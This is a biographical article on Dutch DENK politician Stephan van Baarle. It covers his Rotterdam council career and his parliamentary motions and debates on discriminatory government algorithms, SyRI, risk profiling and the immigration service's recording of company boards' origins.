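# Stephan van Baarle: from Rotterdam councillor to leader of DENK in the Dutch parliament

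## Early career and the Rotterdam council, 2015 to 2022

Stephan van Baarle, a Dutch politician born in Rotterdam in 1991, sat on the city's municipal council from March 2018 to March 2022 and led the group of his party, DENK, for the first three years. He entered the House of Representatives, the directly elected chamber of the Dutch parliament, on 31 March 2021 and has led DENK's group there since August 2023.

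DENK is a small party that has won three of the House's 150 seats at every election since 2017. Its founders, Tunahan Kuzu and Selçuk Öztürk, were Labour MPs of Turkish descent. They left Labour in November 2014, after Lodewijk Asscher, Labour's deputy prime minister, proposed to monitor several Turkish Islamic organisations. In February 2015 they named their new group DENK, which means "think" in Dutch and "equal" in Turkish. The party campaigns against racism and discrimination and draws most of its support from voters with Turkish and Moroccan roots. Its economic programme is left of centre, but it is conservative on some moral questions, such as sex education in primary schools.

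A party with three seats can rarely change a law, so its MPs rely mostly on motions and written questions. A motion is a short text, put to a vote, that asks the government to act or states the chamber's opinion. It does not have the force of law, but a minister who declines to carry out a motion that has passed has to defend that choice to the majority that voted for it. Some motions ask for no action. In July 2021, for instance, Van Baarle and Beckerman (2021), in *Motie van de leden Van Baarle en Beckerman*, proposed that the House disapprove of the demolition of the Tweebosbuurt, a Rotterdam neighbourhood, on the ground that the United Nations saw a possible violation of human rights in it. Written questions need no majority. An MP submits a numbered list, and a minister or state secretary (a junior minister responsible for part of a ministry's work) must answer it in writing, normally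 within three weeks. The answers commit the government to a version of the facts or a reading of the law, which the MP can then use in a debate or a motion.

Many of Van Baarle's motions and questions concern risk profiles. A risk profile is a set of characteristics that officials or software use to choose whom to check for fraud or other violations. Profiles can make checks more efficient, since inspectors cannot check everyone, but a characteristic in the profile can stand in for something else. A profile with no field for ethnicity can still lead inspectors to check mostly migrants if one of its signs of risk is more common among migrants.

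The childcare benefits scandal made this danger a national issue. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and for years it wrongly treated tens of thousands of people as fraudsters. Officials could stop the allowance and reclaim all of it over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. The authority's selection software also counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, two months before the election that brought Van Baarle into the House.

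### From sociology to the party list

Van Baarle grew up in Rotterdam-Zuid, the part of the city south of the river. He studied sociology at Erasmus University Rotterdam, graduated cum laude and became a junior lecturer there. In the university's alumni interview, *"Friends' Man" and Rotterdammer Stephan van Baarle fights against inequality and exclusion*, he explained why he went into politics. He was at school during the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the rise of Pim Fortuyn, a Rotterdam politician who campaigned against immigration and Islam. He recalled that classmates began to look at each other differently, and that he, the son of a Dutch mother and a Turkish father, became "Stephan the Turk".

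In the same interview he called himself a social constructivist, meaning that he believes a country's residents shape its identity together rather than inherit a fixed one. He was an MP looking back on his career for his old university's website, and his account may be neater than the events were. But the view fits the programme of DENK, which wants to replace the term "integration", which implies that newcomers fit into something already finished, with "acceptance". Van Baarle has called integration an artificial term.

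He was active in the Labour Party in 2014 and moved to DENK when it started in 2015. He worked as a policy officer for its MPs and as director of its think tank, Statera. He also chaired the committee that wrote its programme for the 2017 general election. The programme described racism in the Netherlands as structural and institutional, and pointed to the difficulty people with a non-Western background have finding jobs or internships. Its most controversial proposal was a register of racist acts that would bar the people listed in it from certain jobs.

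DENK split before its first election. In December 2016 Sylvana Simons, a television presenter who had planned to stand for the party, left and accused its leaders of doing too little for gay rights and feminism. She then founded her own party, later called BIJ1, which competed with DENK for some of the same voters.

Van Baarle was fifth on DENK's list in the March 2017 parliamentary election. Dutch voters choose one candidate from a party's list, and the party's seats go to its candidates in list order, unless a lower-placed candidate receives a quarter of the votes needed for a full seat. DENK won three seats. Van Baarle received 408 votes, far too few to take one of them, and returned to his work for the MPs.

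### The council years

In January 2018 DENK presented Van Baarle, then 26, as its lead candidate for the Rotterdam council. DutchNews.nl's *Denk aims high as it reveals candidates for Rotterdam council* reported that the choice surprised many people. He told reporters that he could have gone on reading research papers about inequality but preferred to do something about it. He calculated that the 25,000 votes DENK had received in Rotterdam in 2017 would be worth six of the council's 45 seats, and that six to ten seats could make it the largest group because the vote was split among so many parties.

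DENK won four seats. The estimate was based on the assumption that people who had voted for the party nationally would do so again in a local election, where Nida, a Rotterdam party with Muslim roots, was competing for the same voters. Kuzu, who stood last on the list to attract votes, received almost twice as many as Van Baarle, the lead candidate.

As group leader, Van Baarle had to find a majority for each issue, sometimes with right-wing parties. His clearest success with them came in December 2019, when the council backed a ban on causing a nuisance by using laughing gas in the street. He had proposed it with Leefbaar Rotterdam, a local right-wing populist party that disagrees with DENK about nearly everything to do with immigration, and the liberal-conservative VVD also supported it. DENK was often closer to these parties than to the left on public order.

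The votes of a single evening, 28 November 2019, illustrate how the group moved between the blocs. The minutes of Gemeenteraad Rotterdam (2019) list a series of motions about psychiatric care and addiction:

| Motion | Result | DENK's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Quota for people with psychiatric or addiction problems in flats for the elderly (Leefbaar Rotterdam, VVD and others) | Passed, 21 to 18 | For |
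| Enforcement against homeless Eastern Europeans who cause nuisance (Leefbaar Rotterdam, PVV) | Failed, 15 to 24 | Against |
| Better help for children of parents with psychiatric problems or addictions (GroenLinks, DENK and others) | Passed, 29 to 10 | For |
| Two motions that DENK submitted alone | Both failed, 18 to 21 | For |

DENK voted with the right and against Labour, GroenLinks and the Socialists on the housing quota motion, which would have failed if two votes had gone the other way. Leefbaar Rotterdam, the Socialists and Nida supported both of DENK's own motions, but neither passed. On the help for children, DENK worked with the left, and Leefbaar Rotterdam voted against. One evening is a small sample, but these votes and the laughing gas episode both suggest that DENK's group of four decided issue by issue and had no fixed partner.

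A jury from several Rotterdam news organisations nominated the new group leader for best politician of Rotterdam in both 2018 and 2019.

In the spring of 2020 a leadership fight nearly split the national party. Kuzu stepped down as leader in March, amid reports of a power struggle with Öztürk, the party's chairman. Farid Azarkan, DENK's third MP, replaced him and called on the party board to resign. On 6 May the board, which by then consisted in effect of Öztürk and one other member, announced that it was expelling Azarkan. Van Baarle took Azarkan's side, as did Kuzu and DENK's other local group leaders. The Rotterdam group called the expulsion unacceptable, and Van Baarle demanded that the board resign. Within days the three MPs had reportedly settled their differences, and a month later Öztürk gave up the chairmanship. Azarkan stayed on as leader until Van Baarle succeeded him in 2023.

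### SyRI in Bloemhof and Hillesluis

During the same council term, Rotterdam argued over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), a system that applied risk profiles to whole neighbourhoods. The national government used it to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, and it had a legal basis from 2014. According to *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020), the government had pressed ahead despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation.

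The most detailed public description of how SyRI worked is in a judgment by The Hague District Court (2020). Several public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, jointly asked the minister of social affairs to run the system for a particular project, then handed over their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including taxes, debts, property, housing, pensions, health insurance and any duty to follow a civic integration course. A processing agency replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model.

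The model gave points for each risk indicator it found, with more points for rarer indicators. Only if the total passed a fixed threshold did the agency decode the records and send them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which cases were worth investigating. For those cases, the minister issued a risk report that could stay on file for two years. Nobody had to notify the person concerned, who could find out about the report only by asking. The government kept the actual list of indicators secret but gave a few examples, such as a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year, or several lock-up garages combined with a string of newly registered vehicles.

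Two of the five SyRI projects launched after 2015 were in Rotterdam. The larger controversy began on 25 June 2018, when the city published an official notice, *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis*. From that day the authorities would combine the data of all households, with or without prior suspicion, in the Rotterdam-Zuid neighbourhoods of Bloemhof and Hillesluis and along the nearby Strevelsweg. Where the system turned up an unexpected combination of data, a team from the cooperating agencies would investigate the household. If the team found nothing unusual, the authorities would destroy the data within four weeks.

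According to Privacy First, a foundation that was suing the state over SyRI, residents protested and the dispute reached the council in 2019. The council debated the project that July, and a majority thought it could continue, according to a letter that the trade union confederation FNV (2021) and a civil rights group sent to the councillors almost two years later. FNV was not a neutral source, since it had joined the lawsuit against SyRI, but it was writing to people who had attended the debate and could have corrected it. The letter did not name the parties in the majority, so it does not show where DENK or Van Baarle stood.

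Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb stopped the project anyway. FNV attributed the decision to serious doubts about whether the project was lawful, while DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) quoted the reason as "it went too far".

On 5 February 2020 the court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fraud did serious damage, citing the state's figure of 153 million euros in social security fraud, and that the government should use new technology against it. But they objected that no outsider could check the system. Without knowing the indicators or how the model worked, people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report.

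The same secrecy limited what the court could decide about discrimination. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The Hague District Court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, based for example on a low income or a migration background, but it could not judge from the legislation whether the safeguards were sufficient. This finding was narrower than the claimants wanted, since the court did not establish that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The court did strip the rules for using SyRI of their binding force, and the government did not appeal, as Privacy First noted. DutchNews.nl reported that the newspaper de Volkskrant had found it unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in the other areas that used it.

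### Two seats at once

Van Baarle was DENK's campaign manager for the general election of March 2021 and third on its candidate list. The party again won three seats, so his place on the list put him in the House. He received 2,449 votes, six times as many as in 2017 but far too few to win a seat on personal votes alone.

He kept his council seat after entering parliament, as Dutch law allows. The House of Representatives' profile *Stephan van Baarle* dates his council membership from 29 March 2018 to 29 March 2022, so he held both seats for almost exactly a year. He handed over the leadership of the Rotterdam group in April 2021 and stood only as a supporting name on the list at the municipal elections of March 2022.

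Van Baarle's work in the House overlapped with his work on the Rotterdam council almost at once. On 22 April 2021, three weeks after he entered the House, Van Baarle (2021) asked the interior minister in *Vragen van het lid Van Baarle (DENK)* which rules municipalities had to follow when they used algorithms. A news report about Rotterdam prompted the questions; the city's own auditors had just examined an algorithm that selected welfare recipients for fraud checks.

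## Questions and motions on government algorithms, 2021 to 2024

Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") on 15 April 2021, a week before Van Baarle submitted his questions. The auditors looked at the city's use of algorithms in general and found that it had no complete list of them. Their main example was the welfare model, "analytics uitkeringsfraude", which helped the city decide whom to call in for a benefit re-examination.

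### How the Rotterdam model chose people

Two GroenLinks MPs had also questioned the government about the model, and their exchange with Raymond Knops, the state secretary for the interior, gave more detail on how it worked. According to *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021), the city searched the records of past checks for patterns that went with irregularities. It set some records aside to test whether the patterns also held in cases the model had not seen. The finished model estimated the chance that something was wrong with a person's benefit. The city invited people for an interview based on that estimate, and only then did an official judge whether the benefit was lawful.

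The city defended its design, saying that nationality was not among the inputs and that staff replaced identifying details with codes and screened the output to prevent needless re-examinations. An internal audit had concluded that the developers had thought carefully about bias. But Rekenkamer Rotterdam warned that the model could produce biased results through a stand-in characteristic such as low literacy, and judged the city's measures against this insufficient.

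Knops took up another of the auditors' examples, speaking ability. If past checks found irregularities more often among people who spoke Dutch poorly, perhaps because they had misunderstood a form, a model trained on those checks will give a higher risk score to anyone who does, even a migrant who filled in every form correctly. If, to use invented numbers, 30% of recipients born abroad speak Dutch poorly, against 5% of those born in the Netherlands, a model that used only this characteristic would select recipients born abroad six times as often.

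That would not automatically make the selection unlawful. Dutch law allows indirect distinctions if they serve a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Rotterdam would therefore have had to show that information about speaking ability helped it find irregularities, and that it could not find them as well without that information. The audit was most damaging on this point, because Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Recipients also could not find out how the model had contributed to an invitation.

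The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. In a joint letter to the council, the union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten went further, asking councillors to halt the profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful. The city last used the model in 2021 but continued developing a successor. The newspaper AD reported that the city had cancelled the new system, but in *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, a letter to the council, the mayor and aldermen confirmed only that they had paused its development (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023).

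In the same letter they argued that the model had not wrongly made anyone a fraud suspect. They wrote that a re-examination was a periodic interview, conducted the same way whether the model or a random draw had selected the person, and that most of the irregularities found were mistakes that needed correcting. This may well be an accurate description of the interviews, but the auditors were worried about who had to attend them.

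According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)*, the audit office later examined the subject again at the council's request, and its second report, *Kleur bekennen*, was much milder than the first. The council had adopted rules for the city's algorithms in 2022, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposed revising them, partly on the auditors' advice.

### What Knops answered

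Knops replied to Van Baarle on 3 June 2021. Van Baarle and Knops (2021), in *Vragen van het lid Van Baarle*, covered ten questions, of which five mattered most for what came later:

| Van Baarle's question | Knops's answer |
|---|---|
| Can you rule out that municipalities use ethnicity, origin or nationality to select people? | They may do so only with a legal basis, an objective justification and proportionate means. A general ban in law enforcement would go too far. |
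| Do you share the concern about characteristics that correlate with origin? | Yes. A design guide and a human rights assessment will help organisations spot them. |
| Will you check all municipalities for this? | This is a task for councils, local executives, supervisors and audit offices. |
| Will you tighten the law? | Existing law already covers algorithms, but its open standards need to become easier to apply. |
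| Will you set up a supervisor? | Not for now. Existing supervisors have the powers they need. |

Knops based his argument against a general ban on an example from tax law. For gift and inheritance tax, the law treats Dutch nationals as residents for ten years after they leave the country. The rule applies only to Dutch nationals, so the tax authority has to check nationality to enforce it. The example is sound but does not fully support his argument, because Van Baarle was asking about nationality as a sign that someone might be cheating. A ban could cover that use and still allow checks for rules that depend on nationality.

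The answer about local checks was also awkward because the state secretary was in effect sending the question back to Van Baarle, who was still a member of the Rotterdam council. Knops told the GroenLinks MPs that he had received no indications of similar problems elsewhere, but this was not very reassuring because he also said he had no overview of how municipalities used algorithms.

Knops did point to a search already under way. After the childcare benefits scandal, the House had told the government to clear its risk models of improperly used data on nationality, ethnicity and place of birth. The search covered municipalities only where they were part of a chain of services with other public bodies.

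### The motions of 2021 and 2022

Van Baarle turned two of these disagreements into motions on 28 October 2021, during the debate on the interior ministry's budget. *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s.* (Van Baarle, Den Haan and Simons, 2021, no. 33) asked the government to have algorithms, including its own, checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. It also asked for existing supervisors to be strengthened so that they would step in when an algorithm violated someone's rights. The request was cautious, since it did not challenge Knops's objection to a new supervisor.

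Motion no. 44 directly contradicted his answer on a ban. Its first signatory was Sylvana Simons, who had left DENK in 2016 and now sat in the House for BIJ1. *Motie van de leden Simons en Van Baarle* (Simons and Van Baarle, 2021) called on the government to prohibit ethnicity and nationality as risk factors in the profiles of the police, the tax authority and investigative services. It made no exception for laws that themselves distinguish by nationality, so the tax example could be used against it.

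The next coalition promised a supervisor, and the data protection authority took on the role in January 2023, sooner than Knops's answer had suggested. In a committee debate that February, the Labour MP Barbara Kathmann gave part of the credit for this and for the new public register of algorithms to motions by Van Baarle and by Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks. The full record of the debate is in *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), published by the Tweede Kamer, as the House is called in Dutch. Kathmann often signed motions with Van Baarle and was not a neutral judge, but her account is consistent with the government's change of position, since Knops had seen no need for a supervisor. There was less progress on the ban. In the same debate, GroenLinks was still asking whether the government had carried out Klaver's two-year-old motion to exclude nationality, ethnicity and place of birth from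 risk models.

On 29 March 2022 Van Baarle tabled three more motions, each with Kathmann and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party. The Tweede Kamer's *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* contains the text of all three. No. 828 was about keeping a future European digital identity wallet voluntary, and no. 829 was about spreading the government's guide to non-discriminatory design among private companies. Alexandra van Huffelen, the new state secretary for digitalisation, left both to the judgement of the House, which signals that the government has no objection.

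Van Huffelen did object to motion no. 827, in which Van Baarle asked for an external check on the results of the ministries' search for discriminatory algorithms. She replied that outside organisations were already helping some ministries, and that it was too early to decide whether every ministry needed a check afterwards. She asked Van Baarle to hold the motion until officials had briefed the House, and advised against it if he did not. He answered that ministries got outside help only when they asked for it, and asked what would be wrong with having experts look at the end for anything the ministries had missed. Van Huffelen did not name a drawback and said only that it was too soon. She later changed her mind and promised an independent check.

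The sharper argument that day was over Leijten's motion no. 833, which Van Baarle also signed. She wanted the government to stop profiling people without a specific suspicion until it had cleaned up its data and tested the profiles against human rights. Van Huffelen objected that this would disrupt too much government work, though she admitted she could not guarantee that no unlawful profiling was going on. Van Baarle said that the childcare benefits scandal had come from putting speed and fraud control above the protection of citizens, and that there might be more "racist monsters" among the government's models. He and Van Huffelen agreed that faulty models had to go, but disagreed about whether the government could keep using a model until someone found a fault in it or had to suspend it until someone had cleared it.

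### The committee debate of February 2023

When the committee for digital affairs met on 15 February 2023, the ministries had nearly finished their search. Van Baarle doubted that anyone knew what the ministries had searched. He asked how many government algorithms made decisions automatically and how many were self-learning. Van Huffelen could not say, and she thought the first category was unhelpful because it included traffic lights and speed cameras. She preferred to sort algorithms by risk. A high-risk algorithm was one that used personal data and could endanger fundamental rights, health or safety, for instance by helping to determine who received a benefit.

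She also did not know for certain how many of those there were. Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks said the national government had registered fewer than 30 algorithms, while the Court of Audit, which examines government spending, had counted at least 86.

Van Baarle kept asking for the exact definition of high risk. He had read in earlier written answers that the government had no common assessment framework, and wondered what the ministries had tested their algorithms against. He argued that if they had no shared test and could not count the high-risk algorithms, they could not be sure they had found all the discriminatory ones. Van Huffelen replied that he was mixing up two exercises. The ministries had looked for discrimination and misuse of personal data, whereas "high risk" was a broader category from the AI Act, a European Union regulation still under negotiation. She offered to read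 out the Act's definition later in the debate, but did not.

Her distinction was correct but did not answer his point about the search. Leijten, one of two MPs the House had appointed to follow the clean-up, said every ministry was using a different definition.

The longest dispute was about whether to impose binding rules. The House had earlier adopted a DENK motion asking for binding criteria against discrimination by algorithms, and Van Baarle wanted to know when these would arrive. He complained that the state secretary had so far only handed out manuals and encouraged people to use them. He asked why the government did not write the existing design guide into law instead of waiting for the AI Act to solve everything.

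Van Huffelen said that the draft regulation was quite concrete. Developers would have to identify and prevent bias in their data, high-risk systems would need a human rights test in advance, and a quality mark would show that they had passed. Van Baarle called this too thin because it did not specify exactly what to identify or which test to use. Van Huffelen then conceded that the Netherlands could choose its own tests, and said that an "implementation framework" for the government's algorithms, due in June, would include both the design guide and the human rights assessment. This fell short of the law Van Baarle had asked for.

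Van Baarle said DENK was glad to have a new supervisor but disappointed to get "a supervisor that does not supervise". He had imagined inspectors who walked into organisations and demanded to see their computers, but instead saw a body that would coordinate and hold meetings. Van Huffelen disagreed, saying the data protection authority could investigate any algorithm that processed personal data, could impose fines, and had already fined the tax authority. She conceded that supervision beyond personal data had no legal basis yet. Both descriptions were partly true, since the authority had enforcement powers, but these came from privacy law and predated its new role. Leijten pointed out that it could not, for example, judge whether an algorithm was safe.

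Van Baarle welcomed the external check that Van Huffelen had resisted a year before, but not her choice of the government's own audit service to carry it out. He said the service had overseen the tax authority for years without noticing the childcare benefits scandal. Van Huffelen answered that it had the expertise and had already done the same work well at the social affairs ministry. Leijten added that the service also advised ministries on building their systems, so it might end up checking its own advice. Van Huffelen did not accept this, but agreed to take no irreversible steps until Leijten and her fellow rapporteur had proposed who should do the work.

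Van Baarle also asked for a list of algorithms that outside firms had developed for the government, and for a model contract with firm rules against discrimination. Van Huffelen had no such list. She said the rules would apply no matter who had built an algorithm, and that under the AI Act a government body using a purchased algorithm would have duties as well as the developer. This did not help anyone find the systems already in use.

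He left the debate with some commitments:

- Van Huffelen would draw up a protocol that spring for what officials should do when they found discrimination in an algorithm. None existed.
- By April she would send the results of a study into a possibly discriminatory risk profile in the national population register. She had first promised them for October 2022, and admitted that she should have told him about the delay.
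- She would look into using a planned change to administrative law to carry out another adopted DENK motion, under which the government would have to say when an algorithm had played a part in a decision.

### Four defeats in one vote

Van Baarle and Kathmann put their remaining requests into four motions. They asked for a definition of high-risk algorithms with an overview of their use (no. 989), model contracts for outsourced systems (no. 990), compulsory safeguards against discrimination in the implementation framework (no. 991) and compulsory registration of high-risk algorithms (no. 992). The House rejected all four on 4 April 2023, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023).

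The left-wing opposition and the farmers' party BBB voted for all four motions. The right-wing parties JA21 and Forum for Democracy supported those on the definition and the registration duty, but not the two explicitly about discrimination. Of the governing parties, VVD, CDA and ChristenUnie opposed all four, while D66, Van Huffelen's own party, supported only no. 991. The rejection of no. 991 was also a setback for the earlier motion on binding criteria, because Van Huffelen had proposed to make the rules concrete in the framework.

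The coalition did support some demands for openness. On the same day, the House unanimously backed a CDA motion to make all public bodies tell residents within two years which personal data and algorithms they used in decisions. It also adopted, with the support of all four governing parties, Kathmann's proposal to study expert teams with full access to an algorithm. Perhaps coalition MPs saw Van Baarle's motions as unnecessary, since Van Huffelen had already promised a framework and said registration would become compulsory. As a result, he had to rely on her promises.

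### Ergin takes over

By the spring of 2024 Van Baarle led DENK's parliamentary group, and Doğukan Ergin, an MP since December 2023, spoke for the party on algorithms. Van Baarle still signed the two motions that Ergin tabled on 16 May 2024, which appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek*. In motion no. 1168 they asked the government to support research into the effects of digital systems in education and to inform schools, parents and pupils about the risks. Van Huffelen left the decision on this motion to the House.

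In no. 1169 they proposed a single Dutch quality mark for high-risk algorithms, which the supervisors would draw up with the data protection authority coordinating. Van Huffelen advised against it, saying that the AI Act already provided for a mark and that one national version could not suit everything from customer service to lifts. Ergin offered to replace the Dutch mark with guidance for each sector on how to meet the Act's requirements. Van Huffelen was willing to drop her objection if the motion was no longer about a quality mark and she could see the new text.

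Ergin's new text, no. 1174, asked for sector guidance, but its final paragraph still referred to "the central quality mark". According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek* (2024), the House rejected the motion on 21 May. D66 and the CDA voted for it, while the VVD and the new centrist party NSC voted against. Van Huffelen had said she was already discussing such guidance with the supervisors, so the defeat did not mean the work would stop. The education motion passed with support from the VVD and NSC.

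The register that Van Baarle and Kathmann had wanted to make compulsory filled slowly. In 2023 Van Huffelen aimed to include the national government's algorithms by the end of that year. By February 2025 the target was the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. Ergin proposed a motion asking Van Huffelen's successor, Zsolt Szabó, for a simple list of all algorithms whose selections affected people without meaningful human involvement. Szabó advised against the motion because the register would provide the information. Ergin replied that the register contained 4 percent of the government's algorithms.

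## Debates on ethnic profiling, discrimination and fraud control, 2022 to 2026

Ethnic profiling means using ethnicity, origin or nationality to select people for checks without an objective justification. The phrase "without an objective justification" mattered a great deal in the debates of 2022 because it left officials some room to use origin, and Van Baarle wanted that room to be as small as possible.

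The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had drawn up a legal test for risk profiles, which the government presented to the House in December 2021. According to Leijten, Van Dijk and Van der Burg (2022), in *Vragen van de leden Leijten en Jasper van Dijk (beiden SP)*, a public body may distinguish by race or nationality only in exceptional cases and for very weighty reasons, and origin may never be the only or the decisive criterion. The Tweede Kamer's record of a committee debate on 24 February 2022 shows that Van Baarle asked the interior minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, to require every public body to apply the test before any kind of profiling.

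Faissal Boulakjar of D66 doubted that a test was the right tool. He asked why thousands of officials should train in a complicated procedure when the answer would be no in 99 cases out of 100. He wanted a ban, and the House had already adopted a D66 motion against using ethnicity to fight fraud. Leijten thought that even with a ban, discrimination could easily return through postcode, income and low literacy, which the institute had named as neutral criteria.

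The argument continued in a short debate on 13 April, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*. Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie and Songül Mutluer of Labour asked the government to investigate an explicit ban on using nationality and ethnicity in the profiles that law enforcers use to look for possible offenders. Van Baarle joined them in signing another motion, no. 293, to have a state commission on discrimination explore whether the use of race or nationality in profiles could be limited to protecting or supporting people.

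The motion was milder than the ban he and Simons had proposed six months earlier. Salima Belhaj of D66 saw a risk that its exception for protection could let back in much of what the signatories opposed. She recalled a lawsuit over profiling by the military border police, in which defenders of the practice had said that officers needed to stop young women of certain nationalities because they might be victims of trafficking. Bruins Slot accepted the motion on behalf of the government, without a vote.

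Leijten and her fellow Socialist Peter Kwint also tabled a reworded version of Leijten's rejected March motion on halting untested risk profiles. Bruins Slot advised against it on the same ground as Van Huffelen. The House rejected it too on 19 April, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2022). DENK and D66 voted for it, and the other three governing parties voted against.

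### Giethoorn and internships

Van Baarle's own two motions in the April debate were about how the authorities respond to discrimination by others. The television programme Zembla had reported on a Turkish-Dutch family in the village of Giethoorn who had faced racist abuse and vandalism for years. Van Baarle, who had visited the family, said the police had sent them away when they wanted to file a complaint and had called the incidents mischief.

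With Mutluer and Belhaj, he asked the government to find out why the authorities had failed the family and whether the official instructions on handling discrimination were well enough known. He also wanted it to repeat a study of local policy, because the last one had found that only one municipality in three had a concrete policy against discrimination. In February he had suggested legally requiring municipalities to have one.

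The second motion called for a proposal for a numerical target, so that the House could hold the government to a result. Van Baarle suggested several measures, including people's willingness to report discrimination, the number of police complaints and how much discrimination people experienced. These would not be equally useful, because complaints could rise if discrimination was getting worse or if victims had begun to trust the police, and any target would need a way to distinguish the two. Bruins Slot left both motions to the judgement of the House.

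Van Baarle also supported a proposal by Mutluer on internships, which students from migrant families often struggled to find. The national coordinator against discrimination had called for an end to applications for internships. Mutluer and Van Baarle wanted the government to allocate its own internships in consultation with schools and to discuss the same approach with private employers.

Kwint agreed with the aim but thought students also needed to learn how to apply for a job. Mutluer replied that schools could teach this separately.

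Hatte van der Woude of the VVD worried that small firms would offer fewer placements if they could not meet a student first, which would hurt the students the motion was meant to help. Mutluer disagreed, though she accepted that a student had to suit the organisation. She held the motion until the coordinator had presented his own programme, as Bruins Slot had requested.

### What the immigration service recorded

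In May 2022 the investigative programme Argos reported that the Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND) had recorded the origin of company boards in a risk assessment system. Argos had obtained the documents through a freedom of information request. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible for migration, explained the system in a letter to the House (Tweede Kamer), *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2022).

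The system covered "recognised sponsors", companies that the IND trusts to bring in skilled migrants. The IND normally decides on their applications within two weeks, without asking for supporting documents. In return, sponsors must follow rules. From 2014 to May 2021, the IND used a risk model to estimate which sponsors might break them. If a company scored high, staff looked more critically at its status or its applications, for example by requesting extra documents.

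Four indicators determined the score: the company's size, its sector, whether it had a website and whether it had business premises. The IND also stored other data in case it wanted to adjust the algorithm later, which it never did. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, Van der Burg (2022) listed eleven stored items, including the four indicators. Most of the rest were ordinary company details such as legal form and founding date, but one was the composition of the board.

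The official handling the file filled in this field from the trade register, choosing "Dutch", "Western", "non-Western" or a combination. Other options covered boards run by another company and untraceable origins. Two companies of the same size and in the same sector, both with a website and an office, would therefore get the same score even if one had a Dutch board and the other a non-Western one, but the IND would label them differently in its files.

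Mutluer and Van der Burg (2022), in *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA)*, traced the field to an "incorrect assumption" that people in some parts of the world had a different attitude to legal rules, and that directors born there would therefore break them more readily. Van der Burg could not find any specific case that had prompted it.

In 2017 the IND's own lawyers advised it to stop using the model, and objected specifically to the board field. The IND stopped only in 2021, after the childcare benefits scandal and an internal review of the model, and did not announce that it had done so. Van der Burg said the service had felt little urgency because nobody worked with the data. Staff can no longer open the data, but archive rules require the IND to keep it for 50 years.

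### The debate of 15 September 2022

DENK requested a debate, which the Tweede Kamer's *Bericht dat de IND zich schuldig zou maken aan etnisch profileren* records in full. Only two other parties, the VVD and D66, sent a speaker. Van Baarle called the data a "racist blacklist" and asked Van der Burg to acknowledge institutional racism. He also asked whether the companies had suffered consequences and whether they would get a notification and an apology.

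Ruben Brekelmans of the VVD asked Van Baarle why he spoke of racism rather than discrimination. Brekelmans argued that racism was about skin colour, and that a "non-Western" director might come from Russia or the Balkans. Van Baarle replied that racism was broader. The IND had assumed that people from elsewhere were less able or willing to follow Dutch rules, and he saw this as a belief in superiority.

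Brekelmans was right that the categories did not follow skin colour, but his definition was narrower than the one in Dutch law. In their exchange about the IND, Leijten and colleagues treated ethnicity as part of the legal ground of "race". Van Baarle's usage was also consistent with his request to Bruins Slot in February to remove "race" from legislation because there was only one human race. In his view, racism required only a belief that some people's origin made them inferior, not the existence of races. The assumption that Van der Burg had already called incorrect is close to that belief.

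Despite the disagreement over the word, there was a fair amount of agreement. Brekelmans said the recording was wrong and, when Van Baarle pressed him, that it was "clearly ethnic profiling", although he added that the IND had not used the data to assess anyone. He also asked why, if the matter was so terrible, the chamber was almost empty. Van Baarle said he was disappointed that the other parties were absent. Their absence was a poor measure of their concern, since ten of the absent groups later voted for his inquiry.

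Brekelmans mainly worried that the IND would become afraid to use nationality at all. He challenged Van Baarle to process an asylum application without it, which is impossible, but Van Baarle had not asked for that. Like Knops's example from tax law, Brekelmans's asylum example concerned a rule that depends on nationality, not a prediction of who will cheat.

Amnesty International (2022) had taken a similar position in a letter to MPs the day before, asking for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in profiles meant to identify possible offenders without a specific suspicion. Amnesty insisted on including nationality because public bodies often thought they could use country of birth or a second passport as long as they did not call it ethnicity.

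Brekelmans had a better example in espionage. If Russian intelligence was sending its people on tourist visas, he thought the authorities could use profiles to look for them. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 answered that a concrete lead of this kind was different from an algorithm that predicted fraud. Brekelmans then argued that if Russia, China or Iran was trying to acquire certain knowledge, the IND could reasonably look harder at students from those countries who applied for visas to take relevant courses. Dekker-Abdulaziz's distinction applies to a known spying operation, but less well to a general check on every Iranian physics student, which Amnesty's ban might well rule out. These examples did not justify the IND's old model, for which Brekelmans himself saw no objective reason.

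### Could officials have used the data?

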